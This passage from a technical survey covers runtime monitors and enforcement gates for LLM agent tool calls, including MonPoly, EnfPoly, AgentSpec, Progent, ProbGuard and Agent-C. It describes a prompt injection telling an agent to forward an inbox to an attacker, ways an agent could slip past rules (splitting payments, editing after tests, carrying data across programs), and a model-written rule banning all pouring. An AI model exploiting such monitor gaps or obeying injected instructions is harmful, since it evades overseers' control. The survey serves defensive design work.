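- The temporal formula is `always (next → previously hasnexttrue)`. Legunsen, Marinov and Rosu (2015) give it in JavaMOP's own notation as `[](next => (*) hasnexttrue)`.

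For a policy about agents, the choice of formalism is mostly a matter of convenience. Regular expressions suit a fixed procedure such as build, test, deploy, and temporal logic suits a condition on a single step. Grammars are more expressive because they can match pairs nested to any depth, which a finite-state machine can't.

A JavaMOP specification defines the property, the events, and a handler, which is the code to run when the monitor finds a violation. Each event definition specifies whether the event occurs before or after a method call. A gate needs events that occur before the call, because it can't prevent a call that has already run. JavaMOP weaves the monitoring code into the Java program, so its monitors are inlined, as SASI's were.

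Agents often write Python rather than Java, and *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) brings parametric slicing to Python with a tool called PyMOP. In its example, a program opens one file and then checks that file's access permissions, and it checks a second file's permissions twice. Neither file's slice breaks the rule, but a monitor that dropped the file names before slicing would wrongly report a violation.

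The main conceptual limitation of parametric slicing is that parameters can appear only at the outermost level of a policy. It can't express "For every file in a deployed commit, some owner of that file has approved the commit", because "some owner" depends on the file. Roşu and Chen accepted this limit because it let them swap one specification language for another. They also point out that nested parameters are harder to understand and tend to slow monitors down.

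EAGLE, an early rule language partly from NASA Ames, took the opposite approach and put everything into one very general language. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring* that users define their own temporal operators with recursive rules. For example, *always* F means that F holds now and *always* F holds at the next step. Each rule also has a marker that fixes its value at the ends of the trace. When the run ends, a pending *always* counts as true, while a pending *eventually* counts as false because the event never came. Rules can take data values and clock times as arguments, and can express requirements such as "every login has a matching logout". Roşu and Chen observe that such general languages tend to be slower, because there are fewer assumptions about the formulas that a tool can use to optimise monitoring.

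### What JavaMOP costs

Roşu and Chen measured JavaMOP on DaCapo, a standard set of Java benchmark programs, using five rules about collections and iterators. Running time rose by less than 80% for most of the programs, but by much more for three that use very many iterators. The increase was largest for `bloat`, ranging from 448% to 1,203% depending on the rule. In its normal 3.6-second run, `bloat` creates 941,466 iterators and makes about 156 million calls that the monitor has to process.

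When checking the rule against changing a collection during iteration, JavaMOP slowed `bloat` down by 569% and used 147 MB of memory, while Tracematches, a rival tool, slowed it down by 19,194% but used only 7.7 MB. RV, a commercial successor to JavaMOP, kept the slowdown on `bloat` below 260% for each rule, partly by discarding monitors that could no longer report anything.

These figures overstate the problem for a gate on tool calls. An agent making one tool call per second for a year would produce about 32 million events, a fifth of what `bloat` produces in a few seconds. The figures matter more for a monitor inside code the agent has written, since that code can run as fast as any other program.

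Guan and Legunsen tested JavaMOP on more ordinary software. They ran the developers' own tests in 1,544 open-source projects while monitoring 160 rules about the correct use of Java's standard library. The tests took 23.6 times as long on average, with a median of 7.9 and a maximum of 5,002.9. However, JavaMOP spent 60.5% of the total time inserting its checks into the code rather than monitoring. A program in regular use goes through this step only once, at start-up, but an agent that writes a new script for every task would have to repeat it each time.

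The study also found that only 0.13% of the traces were unique. The rest repeated the same events at the same places in the program, so they could not reveal new bugs. A gate can't skip such repeats, because it has to refuse a forbidden call every time an agent tries it.

Some of this memory use is unavoidable. For the rule "authenticate a key before using it", Roşu and Chen show that any monitor must store every authenticated key unless it has some information about the program. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish valid keys from invalid ones. The number of keys has no limit, so the monitor may slow down and eventually run out of memory. RV can free some memory because Java objects disappear when the program no longer needs them. For example, once an iterator is gone, the program can't misuse it, so RV can discard its monitor. A commit's name, however, is only text, which the agent can repeat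 at any time. A gate therefore has to store every approval permanently, unless the policy lets approvals expire.

### Adding data and time limits to the logic

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express such an expiry. It is "first-order" because its formulas can refer to data values with "for all" and "there exists", at any depth. It is "metric" because its temporal operators can carry time limits. The policy "deploy commit c only if someone approved c within the last 24 hours" becomes

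$$\mathit{always}\ \forall c.\ \bigl(\mathit{deploy}(c) \rightarrow \mathit{once}_{[0,\,24\mathrm{h}]}\ \mathit{approve}(c)\bigr).$$

Each point in the trace has a timestamp. The formula $\mathit{once}_{[0,24\mathrm{h}]}\, F$ holds if F holds now or held at some point in the previous 24 hours. The operator *since* can also have a time limit.

MonPoly is a monitor for this logic. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues introduced its algorithm in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, trace the idea back to a method for checking consistency rules in databases that keep a history, and MonPoly does work much like a database. It looks for violations, so it takes the negation of the policy:

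`deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] approve(c)`

Whenever new events arrive, it evaluates this formula from the inside out:

1. It puts the new events into tables, one for each event name. The tables for `deploy` and `approve` each have a single column, for the commit.
2. It updates a stored table for the `ONCE` part by adding the newly approved commits and removing those whose approval is more than 24 hours old.
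3. It takes the rows of the `deploy` table that have no match in the stored table. Each remaining row is a violation and names the commit concerned.

The example below shows the stored table over 31 hours.

| Hour | Event | Stored table | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | A | none |
| 10 | approve(B) | A, B | none |
| 20 | deploy(A) | A, B | none |
| 30 | deploy(A) | B | A |
| 31 | deploy(B) | B | none |

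By hour 30, the approval of A has expired and is no longer in the table, so MonPoly reports the second deployment of A. The time limit makes the policy stricter and also saves memory. Without a limit, the table could only grow, and in the worst case MonPoly would need space polynomial in the length of the trace so far.

MonPoly can also compute sums, counts and averages over a time window. It can therefore catch an agent that splits a payment to get around the per-call rule against transfers above some amount. In an example from Basin and colleagues, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two withdrawals 40 days apart, so he stays within the limit.

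Alice's case also shows how easily a formula can fail to express the intended policy. MonPoly's tables are sets, so two identical rows count as one. Her two withdrawals have the same user and amount, so with a simple formula MonPoly would add up only $6,000 and find no violation. The policy's author must include each event's position in the trace so that both withdrawals are counted.

MonPoly treats events that share a position as simultaneous, and a window that begins at zero includes the present. If a gate records an approval and a deployment of the same commit at one position, the policy above holds even if the deployment came first. An agent that issues several tool calls at once could produce such a trace, so the gate should give every event its own position.

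### Formulas that MonPoly rejects

MonPoly checks a formula before it starts monitoring and rejects those that its tables can't handle. There are two main reasons for a rejection.

One is an infinite table. On its own, `NOT ONCE[0,24h] approve(c)` matches every commit name without an approval in the past 24 hours, and there are infinitely many such names. In the full formula, `deploy(c) AND NOT ...` limits the matches to commits that the agent is deploying, so the table is finite. The restrictions come from database query languages, which have the same problem.

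This problem is easy to run into by accident. Suppose the approval also records the reviewer m, and a policy writer writes `deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] approve(m,c)`. Every possible m would satisfy this formula if nobody had approved the commit, so MonPoly rejects the formula. The writer has to use `NOT ONCE[0,24h] EXISTS m. approve(m,c)` instead, which is true when no reviewer has approved the commit in the past 24 hours. Basin and colleagues work through the same mistake with reports that a manager must approve within six days. MonPoly tries to repair formulas automatically but fails on that one, so the writer has to rewrite it by hand. The underlying algorithm can also represent infinite sets by using automata instead of tables, which removes the need for such restrictions but makes it much slower.

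MonPoly also rejects formulas that refer to the future without a time limit. It rejects "eventually someone approves the report" but accepts "someone approves the report within six days", delaying the verdict until it has read the events of those six days. This delay is fine for an audit, but a gate can't wait six days to decide on a call, so its policies should depend only on the past and the present.

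### Monitoring 26 billion events at Google

In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked policies on the logs of a large distributed system. The logs covered two years and contained over 26 billion events, or 0.4 TB of data. The researchers divided the logs into slices and used the map-reduce framework to run a separate copy of MonPoly on each slice in parallel. Google's logs had 100 times as many events as those in an earlier study for Nokia, which checked rules on the use of sensitive mobile-phone data, such as locations and call records.

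The Google study is good evidence that people can express real policies in this logic and check them on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence for gates, because the logs already existed and the researchers could process the slices in parallel and at any speed. A gate must return a verdict before the next action runs. In 2017, Basin and colleagues were still working on a parallel version for live events.

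### DejaVu and VeriMon

Two other monitors support similar logics. DejaVu uses a different data structure, and the other comes with a proof. As Kekatos and colleagues describe it, DejaVu decides first-order past-time formulas with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram represents a true-or-false function of several bits as a graph and merges identical parts. DejaVu encodes data values as strings of bits, so a set of values becomes a function that is true for its members. If commits A, B, C and D have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the set containing A and B is the function "the first bit is 0", and the diagram can ignore the second bit. The complement of a set is as easy to represent as the set itself, so a bare negation is less of an obstacle than with MonPoly's tables. Without an extension, DejaVu has no time windows, so it can check that someone has approved commit c, but not that this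 happened within the last 24 hours.

VeriMon addresses possible errors in the monitor itself. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a monitoring algorithm correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. (This is Joshua Schneider, not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) They then extracted an executable monitor from the formal development and compared its output with other tools' output on the same input to look for discrepancies. The algorithm is a simplified variant of MonPoly's, according to Schneider and Traytel's *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019).

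A machine-checked proof comes closer than testing to Anderson's third requirement, complete analysis of the mechanism. But it covers only how the monitor computes a verdict from events and a formula, not the event mapping or the choice of policy. Errors in the monitor may be less of a problem in practice than errors in those two parts, since MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon all gave the same verdicts when Kekatos and colleagues ran them on a set of recorded agent attacks.

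| | MonPoly | DejaVu | VeriMon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of data | finite tables | binary decision diagrams | finite tables |
| Time windows | yes | only with an extension | yes |
| Machine-checked proof | no | no | yes |

### From detection to enforcement

MonPoly reports violations but does not prevent them. One can build a gate around it by saving its state before each event and restoring that state after a violation. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, describes this construction and then presents a more direct solution, an enforcer called EnfPoly, which adds about 500 lines of code to MonPoly.

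EnfPoly refines the division into preventable and observable events by distinguishing events that the enforcer can suppress, events that it can cause, and events that it can only observe. A user marks the first kind with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, for example `deploy(string)-` and `report(string)+`. In the paper's running example, an enforcer that controls a set of doors can keep a door from opening and can close one, but it can only observe people knocking.

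Whether EnfPoly can enforce a policy depends on what a violation looks like. Hublet and colleagues consider policies of the form "always F", where F doesn't depend on future events. They prove that such a policy is enforceable exactly when it can be rewritten as "never V", where every alternative in V contains a guard. A guard is either a present event that the enforcer can suppress or the present absence of an event that it can cause. The enforcer can therefore always prevent a violation by suppressing or causing the relevant events.

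| Policy | Pattern V | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy c only with an approval from the last 24 hours | `deploy(c) and not once[0,24h] approve(c)` | suppress `deploy(c)` |
| Leave no incident x unreported for 55 minutes | `not report(x) and ((not report(x)) since[55m,∞) incident(x))` | cause `report(x)` |
| No test may fail after a deployment | `test_fail and once deploy` | impossible |

The last pattern has no guard, because the gate can only observe `test_fail` and the deployment is already in the past.

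No algorithm can decide for every formula whether such a rewriting exists, so EnfPoly checks the structure of the formula as written. Policy writers may therefore have to rewrite an enforceable policy before the tool accepts it. EnfPoly uses a similar approximation to ensure that a formula doesn't depend on the future. Formulas with only past-time operators always pass this second check.

At each position in the trace, EnfPoly uses MonPoly's algorithm to find the values for which V holds. If the agent tries to deploy commits A and B together and only B has a valid approval, V holds only for A. EnfPoly then goes to the guard and suppresses `deploy(A)`, while `deploy(B)` goes ahead. It can also suppress some events and cause others at the same position. One of the door policies forbids opening a door within 5 time units of closing it, and also forbids leaving a door open for 5 units. If door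 1 opens at time 0, door 2 closes at time 1, and someone tries to open door 2 at time 5, EnfPoly keeps door 2 shut and closes door 1.

Repairing one violation may create another, so EnfPoly checks again after each change until no violation remains. Suppose a policy forbids opening door 1 and also requires door 2 to close at every step at which door 1 does not open. An attempt to open door 1 violates the first part. Once EnfPoly suppresses it, the second part fails, and EnfPoly has to close door 2 as well. To ensure that this loop ends, Hublet and colleagues assume that no event is both suppressable and causable, since the enforcer might otherwise suppress and cause the same event forever. Most tool calls would be both, because a gate can refuse a call or make one itself. EnfPoly accepts such events if each needs only one of the two roles in the policy.

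When EnfPoly causes an event, it can fill in the arguments only with values from the trace or the formula. It can call `report` with the number of the incident, but it can't write a description of what happened. It also acts only when it receives a new position in the trace. If the agent produces no events after an incident, nothing triggers the report at minute 55 unless a clock sends regular updates. Two later enforcers, WhyEnf and EnfGuard, are proactive, meaning they can issue a command when a deadline arrives without waiting for another event. This lets them enforce some policies about what must happen in the future.

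Hublet and colleagues measured EnfPoly's speed on a machine with a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i5 processor, using random formulas and random traces with 1,000 positions. EnfPoly took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average, and less than 10 microseconds in most settings. Enforcement took up to 50% longer than monitoring the same formula with MonPoly, but it was 4 to 20 times faster than the method of saving and restoring MonPoly's state.

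They also compared EnfPoly with GREP, an automata-based enforcer that can't handle data values. EnfPoly needed 40% to 90% less time on two of three policies. On the third, GREP was up to 20% faster when events were frequent. EnfPoly's memory use stayed constant during these runs, while GREP's grew with the length of the trace.

The traces were synthetic, and the comparison with GREP excluded communication time between the program and the enforcer. Enforcing a policy that requires storing thousands of approvals could also take longer than these tests suggest. Even so, a language model typically takes a second or more to propose its next tool call, so the user would hardly notice a check a thousand times slower than EnfPoly's average.

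## AgentSpec: rules triggered by an agent's next action

EnfPoly is fast enough to check an agent's tool calls before they run, but its users have to write policies in temporal logic. AgentSpec is a simpler language designed for agents. Each rule specifies an event, some conditions and what should happen if they all hold. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes it as the first framework that systematically enforces customizable constraints on language-model agents at runtime. Wang and colleagues presented it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026.

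### A complete rule

One of their rules, slightly rearranged and with a shorter name, is for an agent that writes and runs Python code:

```
rule @untrusted_page
trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    write_to_io
    request_untrusted_source
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

`PythonREPL` is the tool that runs the code, so AgentSpec evaluates the rule whenever the agent is about to run a program. The first check is true if the program outputs content, and the second is true if it requests a web address that isn't on a list of trusted addresses. A program that downloads a page from an unlisted address and prints its text satisfies both checks, so AgentSpec pauses and asks the user.

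An AgentSpec rule describes the violation, like the negated formulas that MonPoly evaluates. Each check is an ordinary Python function that returns true or false. An exclamation mark negates a check, and a rule applies only if all its checks are true. Rules have no "or", so the deployment policy would need two rules, one for a missing test and one for a missing approval. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches.

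A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's state or the end of its task. Developers can add events for their own domain, such as `pour` for a household robot or `rain_started` for a car. The rule's author then chooses among four kinds of enforcement:

- `stop` ends the run in place of the proposed action.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed. If the user refuses, the run ends.
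- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the author has specified in advance. For example, if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, one driving rule changes the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the language model which rule its plan violated and asks it for a corrective action.

The last option is the closest to an ordinary refusal, but the correction comes from a language model, which may propose another bad action.

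### Where the rules attach and what they can read

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework that runs an agent's loop of proposals and tool calls. AgentSpec intercepts this loop before an action runs, after it produces a result, and when the agent declares its task finished. Only the first interception can prevent a tool call, but a rule triggered at the end of the task could still complete an unfinished duty, such as a missing health check.

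Wang and colleagues are less clear about how much of the trace a check can read. In their formal definition, every check receives the user's instruction and the whole trajectory so far, meaning the agent's past states and actions, but they also write that a check on a proposed action needs only that action and the current state. Checks written by a language model also take the instruction and the trajectory as inputs. A check can therefore read the history, but its author has to write the Python code to do so.

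### Experiments with handwritten rules

For code execution, Wang and colleagues used RedCode-Exec, a data set with 30 risky instructions in each of 25 risk categories. They wrote one rule per category from the risk descriptions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules caught 333 of these programs, or 79%. They claim in the abstract that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The rate is 91% if one excludes two categories in which, on inspection, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the requested flaw. Of the other 31 programs that the rules missed, 22 were in the side-channel vulnerability category.

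The researchers then played the user who inspects each program. They judged 58 of the 333 caught programs harmless and let them run, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization". So about one alarm in six was unnecessary, even on a data set of risky instructions. The experiment included no harmless instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would fire during ordinary, harmless coding work.

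The household experiment used SafeAgentBench, which pairs dangerous instructions for a simulated robot, such as pouring water onto a laptop, with safe ones, such as watering a houseplant. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category. With 12 handwritten rules for 250 risky cases, it completed none. The rules also reduced its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it completed about 7% fewer of them.

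In the much smaller driving experiment, AgentSpec enforced six rules in Apollo, an autonomous driving system, and the car complied with traffic law in all eight scenarios tested. Apollo combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and does not use a language model, so this result shows that the rule format also works in other systems but is not evidence about language-model agents. The rules also came from an earlier project on repairing driving behaviour in these same scenarios.

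Evaluating the checks took 2.83 milliseconds on average for code, where whole runs took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, where whole runs took 9.82 seconds. Reading in a rule took another 1.42 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a user needs to inspect an action or a language model needs to reconsider it, which will usually be far longer.

### Rules written by a language model

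Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For code and household tasks, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For driving, o1 received no example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

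Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for household tasks. Precision normally means the share of flagged actions that are unsafe, and recall the share of unsafe actions that the rules flag. However, they also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which would normally be recall, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% or about 29% of the unsafe cases.

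Given examples of sensitive configuration files, o1 wrote rules that protected only those files. It turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering plants. Another rule did not prohibit putting a kettle filled with wine on the stove. These errors suggest that a person should review generated rules before a gate uses them, even though the scores look high.

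### Progent: permissions for tools and their arguments

AgentSpec allows whatever its rules do not catch. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed to give an agent only the privileges that its task requires, blocks every call that no rule allows. A rule might look like this in simplified notation:

`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

A rule's conditions can compare numbers, match text patterns and test whether a value is in a list. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules. If it blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message so the agent can try something else. Progent's rules resemble those of general-purpose authorization languages such as Cedar, but Progent also lets them change while the agent works.

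A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as tool results come in. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. An update from $P$ to $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this condition. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval.

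In one example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the language model proposes permissions to read email, look up Slack details and post a message. This update needs approval. Once the agent finds that the right Slack account is `alice`, an automatic update restricts posting to that account. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the language model follows this instruction and proposes to allow `send_email`, the solver detects the new permission and Progent requests approval.

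Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

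These results provide little evidence about the solver's contribution, because the researchers configured Progent to approve every new permission automatically, to simulate a careless user. The protection therefore came from the policies the language model wrote. Even without updates, the first policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every new permission, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed review.

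*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent depends on correct policies and doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text output. It also warns that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver ensures this can't go unnoticed, but users who approve updates automatically or without reading them are still at risk.

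### How much history the rules can express

A Progent rule applies to each call separately, and history affects it only through the updates. In the example, the restriction to `alice` depends on an earlier tool result, although that result doesn't appear in the rule.

Progent guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that they shrink when they should. Under the deployment policy, permission to deploy has to lapse after each edit. Progent's language model would have to propose removing the permission, but Shi and colleagues list writing files among the actions after which no update is needed. An agent could therefore test the code, receive permission to deploy, edit the code again and deploy the untested version.

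AgentSpec can express the requirement directly, though the rule itself reveals little:

```
rule @untested_deployment
trigger
    deploy
check
    !tests_passed_since_edit
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The function `tests_passed_since_edit` would search the trajectory for the last edit and look for a passing test after it. Since it is Python code, it can in principle compute any condition on the past that a program can decide. But AgentSpec has no counterpart to *once* or *since*, so each such function is the kind of custom code that Kekatos and colleagues consider hard to audit and reuse. A tool like EnfPoly can't determine from the rule whether it is enforceable, or reduce the history to a few stored bits. (The evaluation of Agent-C, which checks the call history while the model writes the call, includes AgentSpec as a baseline on τ-bench.)

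Some of AgentSpec's published rules do depend on earlier events. In one example, a robot plans to ruin a laptop by finding a mug, filling it with water, picking it up, finding the laptop and pouring. The last action, `pour`, doesn't include a target. The check therefore has to use the earlier step in which the robot found the laptop, or a state that records it, to decide whether the water would land on something that is allowed to get wet.

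The rule about untrusted web pages, by contrast, applies to one program at a time. If the interpreter preserves variables between calls, an agent could download a page in one program and print its text in the next, and neither program would satisfy both checks. The rule can also raise false alarms, because it doesn't follow data within a program. A program that contacts an unlisted site and prints only "done" satisfies both checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis would make detection more accurate.

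### ProbGuard: estimating the risk of a later violation

Sometimes it is too late to act when a violation is about to happen. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The violation occurs when the tenth minute runs out, and a gate can't prevent that by blocking an action. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), written with Poskitt and Sun of the AgentSpec team, proposes intervening when a violation becomes too likely.

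ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by a domain expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded traces, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$.

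A simplified version of the stove example has three states. In *away*, the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. In *off*, someone has turned off the stove. In *overdue*, the robot has stayed away too long. Suppose the traces contain 100 steps that start in *away*.

| Next state | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| away | 60 | 0.6 |
| off | 30 | 0.3 |
| overdue | 10 | 0.1 |

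Let $p$ be the probability of staying safe from *away*. It is 1 from *off* and 0 from *overdue*, so

$$p = 0.6p + 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0,$$

which gives $p = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. The risk in the next step is only 10%, but the risk over the rest of the run is 25%. With $\theta = 0.7$, ProbGuard lets the robot continue, and with $\theta = 0.9$ it intervenes.

A short record may not contain any rare events. If 10 observed steps from *away* included 6 to *away*, 4 to *off* and none to *overdue*, the raw counts would give an accident zero probability. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. The counts become 7, 5 and 1, and $p$ falls from 1 to $5/6$, or about 0.83.

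### What ProbGuard achieved

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded traces per task. In its "stop" mode, ProbGuard ends the run when the estimated probability of staying safe is too low. In its "reflect" mode, it adds a warning to the model's prompt and lets the model choose the action.

| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
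|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| reflect, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour, but largely because it stops the robot from finishing its work. Reflection seems a better compromise, since it reduces unsafe runs by about two thirds and retains 80% of the completed tasks. But reflection only advises the agent and doesn't block its actions, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

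In seven driving scenarios with Apollo, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At $\theta = 0.3$, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. In one of these it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check took. The longest warning time in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At $\theta = 0.5$, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

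For the household agent, calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds on average. Precomputing the answers for all 32 abstract states reduced the delay to less than 50 milliseconds. The number of possible states doubles with each added yes-or-no fact, and Wang and Wei call scalability a key challenge.

### What the guarantee assumes

ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee. Let $p$ be the true probability of staying safe and $\hat{p}$ the estimate from the learned chain. With enough traces,

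$$\Pr(|\hat{p} - p| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wang and Wei use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so with 95% confidence the estimate is off by at most 10 percentage points. For an estimate of 0.75, that range is 0.65 to 0.85, so the true value could be above or below a threshold of 0.7.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors in the experiments because Wang and Wei collected only 30 traces per task or scenario. It would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks, and even a weaker form would require between 185 and 1,016 for driving. Wang and Wei present their results as evidence that the method is useful without certification.

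The estimates assume that the future depends only on the current abstract state. In the stove example, $p$ is 0.75 whether the robot left one minute ago or nine minutes ago, because both count as the same state, *away*. An expert could split that state by elapsed time. ProbGuard does something similar for traffic laws with deadlines by adding a countdown to the chain. But if the expert leaves out a fact that matters, the estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data, and the guarantee doesn't cover this error.

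The estimates also assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded traces, which ProbGuard doesn't update during monitoring. A new model, a different mix of tasks or a prompt injection could change the probabilities. A history-dependent rule such as "no send after reading a secret file" doesn't need this assumption, because its verdict doesn't depend on how often agents have broken it before.

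## Agent-C: checking the call history while the model writes the call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Illinois, introduced Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Agent-C builds the call history into its rule language, whereas AgentSpec can take earlier events into account only through Python functions that each rule's author has to write. Agent-C's rules relate one tool call to another, and a solver checks every proposed call against the rules and the trace so far.

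Each event in Agent-C's trace has four parts: the name of the tool, its arguments, some facts about the tools' data just before the call, and the tool's output. The trace contains no user messages.

### The rule language

A rule takes one of five forms. In the table, P and Q are tools, and the conditions $\varphi$ concern the calls' data.

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Forall(P, φ)` | Every call of P satisfies φ |
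| `Exists(P, φ)` | At least one call of P satisfies φ |
| `Before(P, φ1, Q, φ2)` | For every call of P that satisfies φ1, there is an earlier call of Q such that the two calls satisfy φ2 |
| `After(P, φ1, Q, φ2)` | For every call of P that satisfies φ1, there is a later call of Q such that the two calls satisfy φ2 |
| `Seq(P, φ1, Q, φ2)` | A call of P that satisfies φ1 occurs, then a call of Q, and the two calls satisfy φ2 |

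`Forall` produces per-call rules, such as a ban on deleting the folder `/root`. `Before` corresponds to `always (P → once Q)` with data added. Let $T_t$ be the tool called at step $t$, $x_t$ its arguments, $\sigma_t$ the facts about the tools' data and $y_t$ the output. Then `Before` means

$$\forall t.\ \bigl(T_t = P \land \varphi_1(x_t,\sigma_t)\bigr) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t.\ \bigl(T_{t'} = Q \land \varphi_2(x_t,\sigma_t,x_{t'},y_{t'})\bigr).$$

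`Before(deploy, True, approve, True)` holds if the agent never deploys anything, whereas `Seq(approve, True, deploy, True)` requires both calls to happen. Rules can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "no send after reading a secret file" is the negation of `Seq(read_secret, True, send, True)`.

Each form relates at most two calls, so the language cannot directly express "no edit since the tests passed", which involves three events. If the test and deployment tools both take the code version as an argument, a `Before` rule can instead require a passing test of the same version before deployment.

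The facts about the tools' data come from read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. One such function returns an order's owner, which the trace might not contain because the agent may not have opened the order yet.

### Who may see an order

In τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. Kamath and colleagues turn part of this policy into a rule for opening an order, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

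```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
    f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
    output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The pattern `.*` matches any email address. The label `f` refers to the earlier call, so `output(f)` is the customer number that call returned. The rule requires that an earlier call identified the customer who owns the order.

In one of the paper's test cases, a customer named Sophia Hernandez wants to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order. She claims that his account is also hers. The run below adds a first and a last step to this case.

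| Proposed call | Order's owner | Identified so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the laptop order | Ethan | nobody | refuse |
| find the user with Sophia's email | – | nobody | allow |
| open the laptop order | Ethan | Sophia | refuse |
| open Sophia's own order | Sophia | Sophia | allow |

A rule that only required the agent to identify someone first would have allowed the third call. In the experiment, an agent guarded by AgentSpec identified Sophia and then tried to open Ethan's order. With Agent-C, the agent eventually passed the case to a human colleague.

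### From a proposed call to a verdict

With an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can run and inspect, Agent-C handles each call as follows.

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and has the model write it again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the data queries that the rules for this tool need.
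4. It provisionally appends the call and the answers to the trace.
5. It translates the trace and the policy into a logical formula and passes this to Z3, an SMT solver.
6. If Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, the tool runs and its output completes the event. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues describe as detecting violations during token generation, applies only its type check to a partly written call. It checks the policy after the model writes the last argument and before the tool runs, as other gates do.

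For a trace $\tau$, a proposed call $c$ and a policy $\Psi$, the condition in step 6 is that

$$[\![\tau \cdot c]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!]$$

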